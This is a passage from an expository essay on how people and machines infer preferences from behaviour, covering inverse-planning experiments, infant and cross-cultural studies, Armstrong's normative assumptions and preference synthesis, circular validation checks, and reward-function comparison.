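Another theory is that people use a checklist of features, such as how many candies the chooser gave up and whether the chosen bag was the only one with X in it. Jern and colleagues fitted weights to ten such features. On held-out choices, the checklist reached an average correlation of 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for inverse planning. But in the shock group, a single feature predicted the individual rankings of 21 of the 39 students better than inverse planning did, though the best feature varied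 from student to student. So perhaps half of that group were using a shortcut.

In a second experiment, 160 people recruited online each compared two choosers, with 20 people for each of eight pairs. In the most revealing pair, one chooser had taken a bag with X and A, leaving two bags of two candies each. The other had taken X alone, leaving two single candies. The first chooser gave up more, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but also got something besides X, which suggests a weaker one. A 1974 study had found that people credit the second chooser with the stronger preference, but found no explanation for this. The model gives the same answer, because even someone who loves X might pass up X and A for two other candies she likes, but she would not give up X for any single candy. A third experiment found that people don't expect others to pick their favourite every time, so they seem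 to think of choices as partly random, as the softmax rule does.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Nobody in the candy experiments is weak-willed or misinformed. Evans and colleagues, whose model allows for both, imagine an agent that walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$C(a; s, d) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}$$

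where $\alpha$ measures how reliably it picks the better action, as $\beta$ did before. The expected utility in the exponent is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $U$ denotes the reward function, $d$ is the delay, and $k$ is the agent's impatience. The first term is the reward for this step, reduced by hyperbolic discounting. The second term is the reward the agent expects from later steps, averaged over the possible next situations $s'$ and actions $a'$.

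The agent has to forecast its own behaviour to compute the second term, and Evans and colleagues consider two ways to do this. A naive agent assumes it will weigh things later as it does now. A sophisticated agent knows that when it reaches the donut shop, the delay will be zero and the temptation will be at full strength.

Suppose, with invented numbers and $k = 1$, that a donut is worth 12 points and lunch at a vegetarian cafe 20. The donut shop is three steps away and the cafe is one step beyond it. From the start, the cafe is worth 20/5 = 4 and the donut 12/4 = 3, so the naive agent sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth the full 12 and the cafe only 20/2 = 10, so the naive agent goes in. The sophisticated agent predicts this change at the start. If a five-step route to the cafe avoids the shop, the agent takes it, because lunch by that route is worth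 20/6, or about 3.3, and the donut only 3.

An observer who sees only the walk must infer the rest. In the model, an agent consists of its beliefs about which places are open, its reward function, its type (naive, sophisticated or not given to discounting at all), its impatience and its reliability. If $\theta$ stands for all of these together and $a_{0:T}$ for the sequence of actions, then

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

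The prior $P(\theta)$ is flat within fixed limits, so all values inside them are equally likely at the start. The posterior is a joint distribution over all the unknowns, including what a person wants and what she believes, so a conclusion about one can depend on another. For example, someone who walks past a closed noodle bar on the way to the cafe may have wanted noodles, but only if she thought the bar was open.

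In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent eats at the donut shop on two days out of three and takes the long way round to the cafe on the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. The detour is hard to explain unless the agent was avoiding temptation, and an agent that gives in to temptation would also eat donuts it doesn't much value. A version of the model without discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts, and can explain the cafe visit only as a random mistake. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and rises if the prior gives less probability to very random agents.

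They then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw two walks suggesting that the agent preferred the cafe, followed by either the walk that ends in the donut shop or the detour. The participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for the donut walk, and avoiding temptation got the highest for the detour.

In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier walks or knowing whether the agent was well informed. Thirty-one people judged the donut walk and 40 judged the detour. One explanation for the donut walk was that the agent hadn't known about a nearer donut shop. For each walk, the model and the human judges ranked the same three explanations highest. Mistaken beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation this time, which seems reasonable given how little the judges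 knew.

For the three-day example, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 per cent, but the comparison is weak. One number is a share of people and the other is a probability, and the reported margin of error is 7 points, so people could easily have been evenly split. The result does show that people weren't simply counting meals, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts.

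Evans and colleagues justify using human judges by assuming that people are experts at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings. One of their priorities for further work is to find a standard other than human judgement for algorithms that infer preferences.

### The assumptions people do not notice

The students in the candy experiment and the students in the shock experiment saw the same diagrams but ordered them quite differently. Taking four shocks instead of one suggests that the person finds all of them, including X, fairly mild, whereas taking four candies instead of one is almost no evidence of how much the person likes candy X. The recorded choices didn't show which items were pleasant, so the students had to rely on knowing that people like sweets and dislike pain. Jern and colleagues built the same assumption into the model by setting the average prior value of an item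 at 4 for candies and −4 for shocks.

Evans and colleagues make a similar assumption when they let $\alpha$ run from zero upwards. An agent with a negative $\alpha$ and every reward reversed would fit any walk equally well, as it would for the smoker who supposedly longs to smoke at home. The designers left such agents out of the prior, so the model cannot infer one. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it is still the designers' assumption about what counts as wanting something.

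Stuart Armstrong uses shared assumptions of this sort to explain the everyday skill in *Is my result wrong?*. He supposes that each person has a capacity $E$, roughly empathy, which estimates preferences from behaviour, and a capacity $P$, which predicts behaviour from those estimates. People inherited both, and because evolution had little reason to build a new version for each individual, they differ only slightly from person to person. Let $h_K$ be a history of what a woman called K does in ordinary circumstances, and let H and J be two people who watch her. Then

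$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

where $\check{h}_K$ is K's inner history, including deliberations that only she has access to. H and J agree about K because they interpret the same behaviour in nearly the same way. K agrees with them because she interprets herself that way too. And $P$ predicts well because it evolved together with $E$ and works from what $E$ supplies.

On this account the theorem and the objection are both right. Behaviour doesn't determine preferences without further assumptions, and people can estimate each other's preferences from behaviour because $E$ contains those assumptions. They don't notice these assumptions because everyone they know shares them. Armstrong reports that some of his disputes about the theorem make no progress for this reason. He says that a conclusion doesn't follow without a certain premise, and the other person replies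 that the premise is obviously true, so they may well disagree only about whether it needs to be stated.

The explanation also shows that agreement by itself proves little. People with both capacities reversed would read every preference with the opposite sign, then flip it back when they predict. They would all say that the smoker longs to smoke when she is alone and somehow fails to. She would agree, and their predictions would come true as often as ours, so they would have the same evidence that makes our everyday skill look reliable.

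Such people might not really mean "wants" by their word for it. One reader of Armstrong's piece made a related objection. He suggested that values are like the files on a computer. Someone could simulate every particle in the machine without mentioning files, and changing a few words in Armstrong's proof would show that computers don't have any. On his account, a file is roughly what appears when you open the file viewer, and a person's values are roughly whatever her actions serve better than most other actions would have. That definition rules out a reading in which people constantly frustrate their own wants. But it is also a premise that someone chose to add, which is Armstrong's point, and it is too rough to determine whether a woman who smokes only in company wants the cigarette or the company.

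### What infants can do

If people inherit $E$, some of it should appear in infancy. Researchers can't ask a baby what somebody wants, so they measure how long the baby looks at an event, assuming that babies look longer at what they didn't expect.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether babies take effort as a sign of value. The babies watched animations in which an agent reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one of them. In one animation, described in MIT's *How badly do you want something?*, a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. After watching, the babies expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder for, so they must have used effort, not just how often it reached each goal. The result held in three experiments that varied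 the height, width or slope of the obstacle, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the babies were tracking something more abstract than these features, such as force.

Later work also supports this. In *Dangerous Ground*, one-year-olds who watched an agent jump over deep and shallow trenches were sensitive to the difference in danger, even though the movements were identical and no jump failed. In *Better Together*, fourteen-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took a difficult route to its goal and for 8.1 seconds when it took an easy one, as if they expected it to avoid unnecessary effort. Some infants also allow for mistaken beliefs. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes a study in which cartoon rabbits opened one of two boxes to help someone get a toy. When the rabbits didn't know that the toy had moved, infants tended to look at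 the one that opened the wrong box, where it believed the toy was, but only 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

These babies seem to make a basic assumption of inverse planning, that people put effort into what they value. The experiments can't show whether babies are born with this assumption, because by ten months they could have learned it from watching their parents. In Medical Xpress' *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal from how hard someone* (2017), Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers, left open whether infants start with a blank slate, a rudimentary understanding of goals or a full one.

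Evidence from younger babies suggests that experience matters a good deal. According to Liu (2021), three-month-olds who have not yet reached for things themselves are unsure whether somebody else's reaching is deliberate. They do better after a few minutes' practice with "sticky mittens", which pick up toys on contact. Liu investigated whether babies this young could gain the same insight without the practice.

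Other parts of the skill develop later. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, twelve-month-olds gave no sign of expecting a helper to choose the action that would save the other character the most effort. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik as evidence that children discover at around 18 months that other people can have different tastes. An adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out her hand for some food. Fourteen-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, which they liked themselves, while eighteen-month-olds gave her broccoli.

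By nursery school, children can infer a preference from statistical evidence. If they see someone take five toy frogs from a box that holds mostly ducks, they conclude that she likes frogs, but not if the box is full of frogs. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a simple choice model from economics predicts these inferences. Jern and colleagues later used essentially the same model for adults, so people seem to infer preferences in much the same way from early childhood on.

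### What differs between cultures

A capacity that people inherit should also work in much the same way everywhere, but Armstrong himself mentions evidence of a difference between cultures. In *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984), the psychologist Joan Miller asked Americans and Hindus in India to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. American adults tended to point to the person's character, while Indian adults tended to point to the circumstances.

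Miller also interviewed children aged 8, 11 and 15. The youngest in the two countries gave similar explanations, and the difference grew with age. One would expect this if children start with something in common and then learn the local habits of explanation. Later studies found comparable differences elsewhere. Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, compared newspaper reports of mass shootings and found that an English-language American paper wrote more about the killer's personality, while a Chinese-language one wrote more about his situation. Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed such work in *Causal Attribution Across Cultures* and concluded that people in East Asia also explain behaviour by character, but pay more attention to the situation than Americans do.

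These differences directly affect the choice between planner-reward pairs. One judge might say that a smoker has no willpower, and another that her friends keep offering her cigarettes, but both may still think that she wants to quit. The studies asked why people acted as they did, which isn't quite the same as asking what they wanted. They therefore show that part of $E$ varies, but they don't show that judgements of preference vary as much.

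The evidence supports the view that people are ready from early in life to see behaviour as effort towards a goal, and that experience extends this capacity and culture adjusts it. No experiment so far shows what proportion of the capacity is inherited, and there may be no such proportion. In *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy*, the psychologist Laith Al-Shawaf argues that it is a mistake to treat evolution and learning as competing explanations of behaviour.

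Armstrong claims more than he needs to. Two observers will agree about K if they share assumptions, which could come from either shared genes or a shared childhood. The origin mainly affects how far the agreement extends. If people inherit most of $E$, a stranger from another continent should read the smoker much as her neighbours do. If they learn most of it, both the stranger and the smoker's own great-grandmother may read her much less accurately.

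### Agreement and accuracy

The experiments with cards and walks measured only whether observers agreed with each other. They could not measure whether the observers judged anyone's preferences accurately, because the people who supposedly chose the candies, shocks and donuts did not exist. To measure accuracy, a researcher needs real people and separate evidence of what they prefer, usually their later choices or their own statements.

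For *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* (2016), Vélez, Leong and colleagues invented 32 films that were romances or action films, cheerful or gloomy, and set in the past or the future. Participants watched a computer program or a real stranger choose between pairs of 16 of these films, then predicted the same chooser's choices among the other 16. They were right 77 per cent of the time when the chooser was a program with perfectly consistent tastes and each film came with keywords. They were right 57 per cent of the time when the chooser was a stranger and there were no keywords, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

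The observers were only partly responsible for this. A statistical model given the same choices reached only 59 per cent. Real people chose inconsistently, or for reasons unrelated to the three features, and no observer could have inferred much from choices like those.

In the same experiment, the participants' predictions matched the model's 63 per cent of the time, more often than either matched the stranger's actual choices. These three averages imply that both were wrong on nearly a quarter of the trials, compared with about 18 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. The same evidence had led both to the same wrong predictions, and anyone who checked one against the other would have counted those trials as successes.

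Observers can also make the same mistakes because they project their own preferences onto other people. Some participants in the film experiment seem to have relied wholly on their own tastes when predicting the stranger's. This is often sensible because, as *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* explains, most people belong to the majority on most questions, so their own preferences are a fair guide to other people's. In the paper's simulations, observers biased towards their own preferences did slightly better on average than neutral ones, but one form of the bias persisted even after a lot of contrary evidence. Observers with ordinary tastes will therefore misread people with unusual tastes in the same way, and so agree with each other.

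People can set their own tastes aside, however. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) taught 43 people the food preferences of two agents, one similar to themselves and one very different. The participants then watched the agents play slot machines that paid out food, but couldn't see which food came out. To choose a machine for themselves, they had to infer from the agents' choices which food each machine dispensed. They chose the best machine for themselves equally often after watching either agent, but chose the worst one more often after watching the agent with different tastes. A model that used the agent's preferences to infer what the machines dispensed described participants' choices better than one that copied the agent. Since the participants already knew those preferences, the experiment didn't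 test whether people can discover another person's tastes.

Accuracy matters to doctors because relatives often decide for patients who can no longer speak. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary medical situations, and a relative or other representative tried to predict their answers. The representatives, most of whom had known the patient for years, were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

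Those studies checked relatives' guesses against patients' stated preferences, which can also be unreliable. A healthy person who says she would refuse a ventilator may feel differently when she needs one. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the patients' answers rather than the relatives' guesses.

One reader of *Is my result wrong?* objected that people overestimate how well they read each other, citing someone who concludes that a man "just wants money". Armstrong conceded this, but replied that people agree about a great many things that seem too trivial to mention. If a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, everyone can tell that he is angry and means harm.

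The low scores for films and treatments don't contradict him. Researchers choose questions on which people differ, because it would be pointless to ask whether a stranger would rather watch a romance or get an electric shock. $E$ already excludes an enormous number of absurd interpretations, including all the degenerate pairs. It is much less useful for telling one ordinary person's preferences from another's, which a machine that helps individuals also has to do.

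### Where the shared capacity fails

Armstrong expects $E$ and $P$ to work only in typical situations. People are good at guessing what smokers want because they have met smokers, or at least people who struggled to resist something else, such as cake. If a smoker could rewrite her own desires at will, and turned her craving off every Monday and back on every Friday, her friends would be much worse at guessing what she wanted.

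Another reader asked how Armstrong knew that judgements of this kind wouldn't carry over to new situations. Armstrong answered with an analogy to chess. Chess masters could not easily turn their skill into a program, and the programs that people did write couldn't play other games. He also wondered how a program that had learned only from masters' games would react if its opponent gave up a knight for no reason, since no master does that. The analogy doesn't prove much, and Armstrong agreed that an experiment would be a good idea.

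People's ability to infer preferences should also fail for unfamiliar minds, such as AI systems or beings that are part human and part machine. Science fiction may make such minds seem easier to understand than they would be. Armstrong considers the characters in *Star Trek* more typical, by our standards, than the people of seventh-century China, because the aliens are modern humans with one or two traits exaggerated, while the Chinese of that period thought very differently about hierarchy and good behaviour. Yet even their minds were similar to ours compared with the minds that could exist.

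The equalities in Armstrong's formula are only approximate, even among people alive today. Observers from different cultures, and to some extent any two individuals, will interpret some behaviour differently, and their agreement on other behaviour doesn't show which of them is right. Armstrong still recommends trusting one's intuition when trying to understand another person. He thinks the theorem matters more for people who program powerful AI systems, because such systems could change the world so much that situations no longer resemble those in which human judgement works.

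## Adding assumptions about values, and when a check becomes circular

To interpret people as other people do, a machine needs some of the assumptions that people make without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Formally, a normative assumption is anything that favours some of the planner-reward pairs compatible with a person's behaviour over others, such as a prior probability for each planner, an unqualified statement that people are rational, or an instruction to look at something besides behaviour.

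### What an assumption rules out

The smoker abstains at home but accepts a cigarette from a friend. If an engineer assumes that she does what she values more when she is alone, abstaining at home must score higher than smoking there. This rules out the indifferent planner with its zero reward, which scores the two equally. It also rules out the anti-greedy pair and the negative of the sensible pair, which both score abstaining lower. The greedy pair still fits, because its reward function gives a point for whatever she does. If the engineer also assumes that a cigarette is worth the same to her whether or not a friend offers it, that rules out the greedy pair too, and only the sensible pair remains of the five explanations.

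The engineer observed neither of these things. Someone who smokes only at parties may enjoy smoking only at parties, just as many people enjoy dancing only at parties, and then the added assumption gives the wrong answer. Assuming full rationality instead would have kept the greedy pair and ruled out the sensible one.

Both assumptions also cover only cigarettes. Another pair matches the sensible one on cigarettes but implies that everything else she does is exactly what she wants, including losing her keys and missing her train. This pair isn't quite degenerate, but a machine that relied on it would be useless for anything except cigarettes. The hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest is another mixture of this kind, and Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler than these mixtures.

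A little information is therefore enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but it leaves many near-degenerate ones. There are too many of these to exclude one at a time, since treating a single situation differently produces a new mixture. Just twenty situations can be divided between the two planners in more than a million ways. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most of the extra conditions people had suggested to them, such as making the planner and the reward function about equally complex, came from a wish to get around the theorem and not from any idea of what planners and rewards are.

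### A short assumption about a complicated agent

The sensible pair contains a huge amount of detail about a person's biases, but Armstrong argues that an assumption can pick out the pair without containing all that detail. The assumption can specify where the machine should look, and the machine can get the detail from the agent.

His example is an agent whose program anyone can read. The agent's history is the record of everything it has observed and done so far. The assumption is a short program, $\alpha$, that scans the agent's code for a component $R$ that turns a history into a number, and a component $p$ that takes $R$ and a history and returns an action. It also looks for a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by running $p$ on $R$. If it finds all this, it returns $R$ as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns a reward function that is zero for every history.

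A scanner like this could be far shorter than the reward function it finds. When the scan succeeds,

$$K(R \mid \text{code}) \;\lesssim\; \text{length of } \alpha$$

where the left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that outputs $R$ when given the agent's code. $R$ itself can be as complicated as you like. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that people's mistakes are hard to derive from their behaviour, because $\alpha$ reads the code and that argument allowed only the policy.

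The scanner can't work on every agent, because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any general method for deciding what a program will do, and because programmers can deliberately obscure their code. It can still work on many agents with tidily written code, but not on a human brain, for which Armstrong says $\alpha$ would return zero. He wants a longer version built for humans, which its designers could fill with facts about human psychology, since its answers for other agents wouldn't matter. He sees no reason in principle why this version would have to be as complicated as the preferences it extracts. His argument is that such a version might exist, but nobody has written one.

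The scanner can fail even on tidy software. Engineers often write programs that store costs and pick the action with the lowest cost. Such a program has one component that turns histories into numbers and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, so the scanner would report the costs as rewards and get the agent's wishes backwards. The obvious repair is to require that $p$ choose actions that give high numbers, but this adds another assumption about what wanting is.

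### Reading Alice's code

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show what reading an agent's code can add. Alice has a full house and calls a confident Bob. She can see seven cards, which leaves 990 possible hands for Bob. Only one of them beats hers, so her chance of winning is about 99.9 per cent based on the cards alone.

They write two programs for her. The money program estimates her chance of winning from her own cards and those on the table, stores the result as $P_{win}$, and calls if $P_{win}$ is above one half. The love program ignores the cards, estimates $P_{win}$ from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is *below* one half, since she would like him to win. In this hand, the money program's estimate is 0.999 and the love program's is, say, 0.2, so both call.

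We could learn which program Alice is running by watching more hands. If Bob looked nervous and she had the same cards, the money program would call and the love program would fold. But if she folds a winning hand, she could want to flatter him, or she could want the money and be terrible at reading his face. Armstrong and Mindermann say that with a human Alice, we could probably tell which by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. They add that we would have to make many normative assumptions to do this.

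The code seems to settle whether she is playing for love or money, as long as $P_{win}$ is what its name suggests. Suppose the number stored under that name in the love program is really *Bob's* chance of winning. Then the same code has her call when she expects him to lose, which means she is playing for money and has taken his confidence for a bluff.

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of finding out what an internal symbol refers to. Armstrong proposes to treat it as an empirical question, by checking which facts about the world a variable predicts. For example, we can check over a few thousand hands whether $P_{win}$ goes up when Alice is about to win or when Bob is. This can show that the variable's label is wrong. He warns that anyone who searches through enough complicated combinations of internal variables will find one that tracks almost anything by luck, which would be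 a form of overfitting. The test also works only for agents whose beliefs are mostly true. If Alice consistently misreads Bob, her estimate of her own chances will fall as her real chances rise, and the test would wrongly identify it as an estimate of Bob's chances.

### A utility function from partial preferences

Brains don't have variable names, so Armstrong's plan starts from something smaller than a reward function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method.

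The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison that a person makes in her own mental model between situations that differ in one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each is weighted by how strongly she feels about it. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption, which the facts don't require anyone to make. The assumption avoids the theorem because people who behave identically can still have different mental models.

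At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the procedure has to ask, or work out what she would say if someone did. Questions can create preferences that weren't there before. Armstrong therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't take her far from her normal state of mind. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long and moving description of life there is not. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts start to come apart. (If a plant were conscious, would it still be a plant in the sense we mean?)

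The procedure then groups similar comparisons, extends each group to situations the person never considered, puts the weights on a common scale and adds everything up. In its simplest form, the result for a human $H$ is

$$U_H = \sum_i w_i\, U_i$$

where $U_i$ scores the world by one kind of preference and $w_i$ is its weight. $U_H$ is a utility function, which does the same job here as a reward function. Armstrong chooses this form mainly because he expects it to stay stable when an agent can modify itself, although he knows that human preferences don't look much like it. A person can also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, and these raise or lower the weights.

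Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker's pleasure in cigarettes has a weight of 6 and her concern for her health a weight of 4, so the sum favours smoking. She also wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. If that wish halves the first weight, to 3, $U_H$ favours abstaining. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 4.5, $U_H$ still favours smoking. So whether the machine infers that she wants to quit depends on how much a preference about a preference should count, and a designer has to decide that, at least to begin with. Armstrong admits that the method has many such degrees of freedom. He hopes they won't matter much, because every reasonable version should at least avoid disaster.

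The procedure corrects false beliefs but not bad values. If someone wants to date a particular man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, her $U_H$ includes happiness and respect, and steers her away from him if he would bring neither. But if someone's values are bigoted, their $U_H$ is bigoted too.

### Would the result be good enough?

One reader of the agenda asked how anyone could be confident that even a perfect version of the procedure would capture what people care about. Armstrong pointed to his section on avoiding disasters and said the question needed more research.

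His main argument there is that the sum includes very general preferences as well as narrow ones. Suppose someone's views about autonomy, pain and personal growth, when extended to situations she never thought about, together support killing everyone. The sum also includes her strong preference against killing everyone, which moves the result away from that conclusion.

This is only partly reassuring, because the general preference protects her only if its weight is large enough, and the same procedure that made the mistake also sets that weight. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, which surely include the end of the human race.

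Armstrong then asks how $U_H$ could turn out to be a disaster if it really combines all of a person's preferences, since any standard she holds should already be in it. He answers that some worries don't fit the format of weighted comparisons. Someone might fear a world that would look wonderful to anybody who inspected it but would be horrible to live in. That fear is about the whole project, and turning it into one more weighted comparison might lose the point of it. The designers can therefore keep a short list of such criteria outside the sum and check whether the finished $U_H$ meets them. They can also run the procedure in toy environments and compare the results with what they expected. Armstrong warns them to notice when they are overruling the person with their own judgement, which he thinks may be inevitable, since most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences.

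### Are there any actual preferences to check against?

Another reader questioned whether $U_H$ could be compared with anything. This reader argued that humans are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description, so $U_H$ exists in the AI system's model of the person and not in the person. In this view, once the designers have chosen a model and a procedure, the system has no "actual preferences" to check itself against, and the best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled.

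Armstrong did not dispute this, and replied that it was one reason he writes of synthesising or constructing $U_H$ rather than learning it. In comments on a related project, value extrapolation, he describes the aim as having an AI system construct "reasonable extensions of human values", whereas the older aim was to align the system with actual, idealised human values.

They did differ over how to phrase it. The reader thought it would be a public-relations problem to have to begin every explanation by saying that humans have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested saying that humans have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the system looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. His wording leaves more facts for a model to get right or wrong. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes and wishes she didn't is inconsistent, but the enjoyment and the wish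 are both facts about her, and a model that left out the wish would be incomplete. On this view, the single number someone gets by adding the two together is not a fact about her.

*Goodhart*, an essay named after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it, takes a firmer position and calls for value learning that needs no "True Values". A reader of related arguments objected that they go too far, because showing that a good standard would be hard to find or define doesn't show that there isn't one.

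*Goodhart* suggests that anyone with a favourite procedure should write down how it models people and why that is a good way to do it, then compare it with some reasonable alternatives. This is useful whoever is right. If the smoker's $U_H$ favours quitting whether her wish counts for a half or a quarter, nobody needs to settle how much it counts. With the numbers above, the answer changes with the weight, so the designers know that it depends partly on their choice. Agreement between procedures can still mislead when both make the same assumption, for instance that she was telling the truth.

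### The clickbait detector

Designers put their own judgement into much simpler systems too, usually without thinking of it as a theory of value. Armstrong's example is a program to detect clickbait. The programmers collect examples of clickbait, train a neural network on them, and adjust the settings until the classifications look decent.

Programmers who label an article clickbait are claiming that people are likely to click on it and that it isn't what they really want to read. They could confirm the first claim with a server log. The second is their own estimate of other people's preferences, made with the same capacity that everyone uses to read others. They use this capacity when they choose the examples, and again when they decide that the output looks right and stop. Armstrong points out that they are injecting their own judgements into the system, even though the work may feel like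 debugging.

He thinks this is fine up to a point, because people's judgements are similar. The problem arises if the same programmers then review the detector's output and count their own agreement with it as evidence that the detector reflects what readers want.

If the programmers look down on celebrity gossip, they might mark 200 gossip headlines out of a thousand as clickbait, even though readers were glad to have read the stories. A network that copies the programmers perfectly will match their labels on all thousand headlines and be wrong about the readers on 200. Better training won't help, because it only makes the network reproduce the programmers' prejudice more accurately.

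### When a later check can still fail

The odds that a model is right, after it passes a check, are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

For someone who doubts that there are actual preferences, "wrong" can mean that readers would reject the detector's verdicts. If the programmers keep adjusting the detector until they are satisfied, they will end up satisfied whether it is right or wrong about the readers. Both probabilities in the middle fraction are then 1, so the odds don't change.

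Some checks are circular even though nobody adjusts anything. If a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the smoker's record and then checks that it gives the smoker's usual choice the higher score, the check confirms only what the model assumes. The check would pass for any smoker, including one who wants to quit.

A circular check can still reveal a fault. If the programmers disagree with half of the finished detector's outputs, something went wrong in training, perhaps because someone swapped two labels. If the detector passes, it has learned to reproduce their judgement, which may be all they wanted.

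They could learn more by asking different people. Suppose readers would accept a good detector nine times out of ten and a bad one three times out of ten. If they accept this one, the odds that it is good triple, so someone who began at 50 per cent should move to 75. But if the new judges are colleagues who despise gossip as much as the first judges did, they might still accept a good detector nine times out of ten but accept a bad one eight times out of ten. Their acceptance would then raise the probability only to about 53 per cent. A second opinion is more informative when the new judges have less in common with the first, though no human panel can expose an error that all humans make.

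The judges should also write down their answers before they see the detector's verdict, because they may otherwise talk themselves into agreeing with it. The programmers then must not use those answers to choose between versions of the detector. Suppose a bad detector has a 30 per cent chance of passing, and the team tries ten bad versions and keeps whichever one passes. If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 97 per cent. Choosing a version this way in effect turns the answers into training data, so the team needs a fresh set for the check.

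The hardest thing to test is whether the machine has learned more than its examples. Testing it on headlines left out of the training data won't show this if they come from the same websites and the same month. A critic of Armstrong's agenda describes a program that learns to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. It could get every new drawing of a 17 right and still fail on 33, which needs a sixth binary digit that none of its examples had. For the detector, the equivalent might be video titles, or a style of headline invented after the programmers collected their examples. Armstrong expects systems built this way to do badly on such cases, because the human judgement behind them is reliable only in typical situations.

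The same limit applies to the people doing the checking. A case has to be new enough that the machine can't succeed just by imitating, and familiar enough that the judges know what they think. Many headlines meet both conditions, but perhaps very few cases about a world transformed by powerful AI systems would.

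## Testing on agents whose preferences are known

An engineer can test a learning procedure without relying on human judges by building the agent herself. She chooses a reward function and programs the agent to act on it, perhaps with a deliberate weakness such as impatience. She then gives the procedure only the agent's choices and compares the reward function it infers with the one she chose. Researchers can also run this test on people by teaching them a game with fixed scores and having the procedure infer the scores from how they play.

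In a recovery test, the agent's preferences are known because they are written in its code or in the rules of the game. The programmers of the clickbait detector had only their own opinion of what readers wanted.

### A learner that reverses the order

Suppose a simulated woman compares health insurance plans. Plan A is worth 1 point more to her than her old plan, and plan B is worth half a point more. Plan A is complicated, so when she compares it with her old plan she chooses with a sensitivity of only 0.5. Plan B is simple, and there her sensitivity is 2. (Sensitivity is the $\beta$ of the usual choice formula.) The log-odds of her choices are the sensitivity times the difference in value:

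$$\text{A against old plan: } 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \qquad \text{B against old plan: } 2 \times 0.5 = 1$$

She therefore picks A over the old plan about 62 per cent of the time, and B about 73 per cent of the time. A learner that uses a sensitivity of 1 for every comparison treats the log-odds of these choices as differences in value. It estimates that A is better than the old plan by 0.5 and B by 1, so it recommends B, although A is the better plan for her.

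Asking her the same two questions again won't expose the mistake, because the learner already predicts both answers correctly. Asking her to choose between A and B might, since she would usually choose A and the learner predicts B, but someone has to think of asking that question. In a recovery test, the engineer can look up the true values instead.

Some errors about sensitivity are harmless. If the woman's sensitivity were 2 for every question, the same learner would infer differences of 2 and 1, which are twice the true ones but in the right order. Harmful errors occur when sensitivity changes with the question but the learner assumes it is constant.

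### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

One way to score the learner is by regret. If all three plans are available, it recommends B and the woman loses half a point. But if A is sold out, B is the best plan left, and regret is zero. A learner can therefore have low regret in the situations an engineer tested and still be wrong in a way that matters later.

Adam Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that compares the reward functions themselves, without training a policy on either. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) they introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It draws situations and actions at random, scores them with both reward functions, and computes

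$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

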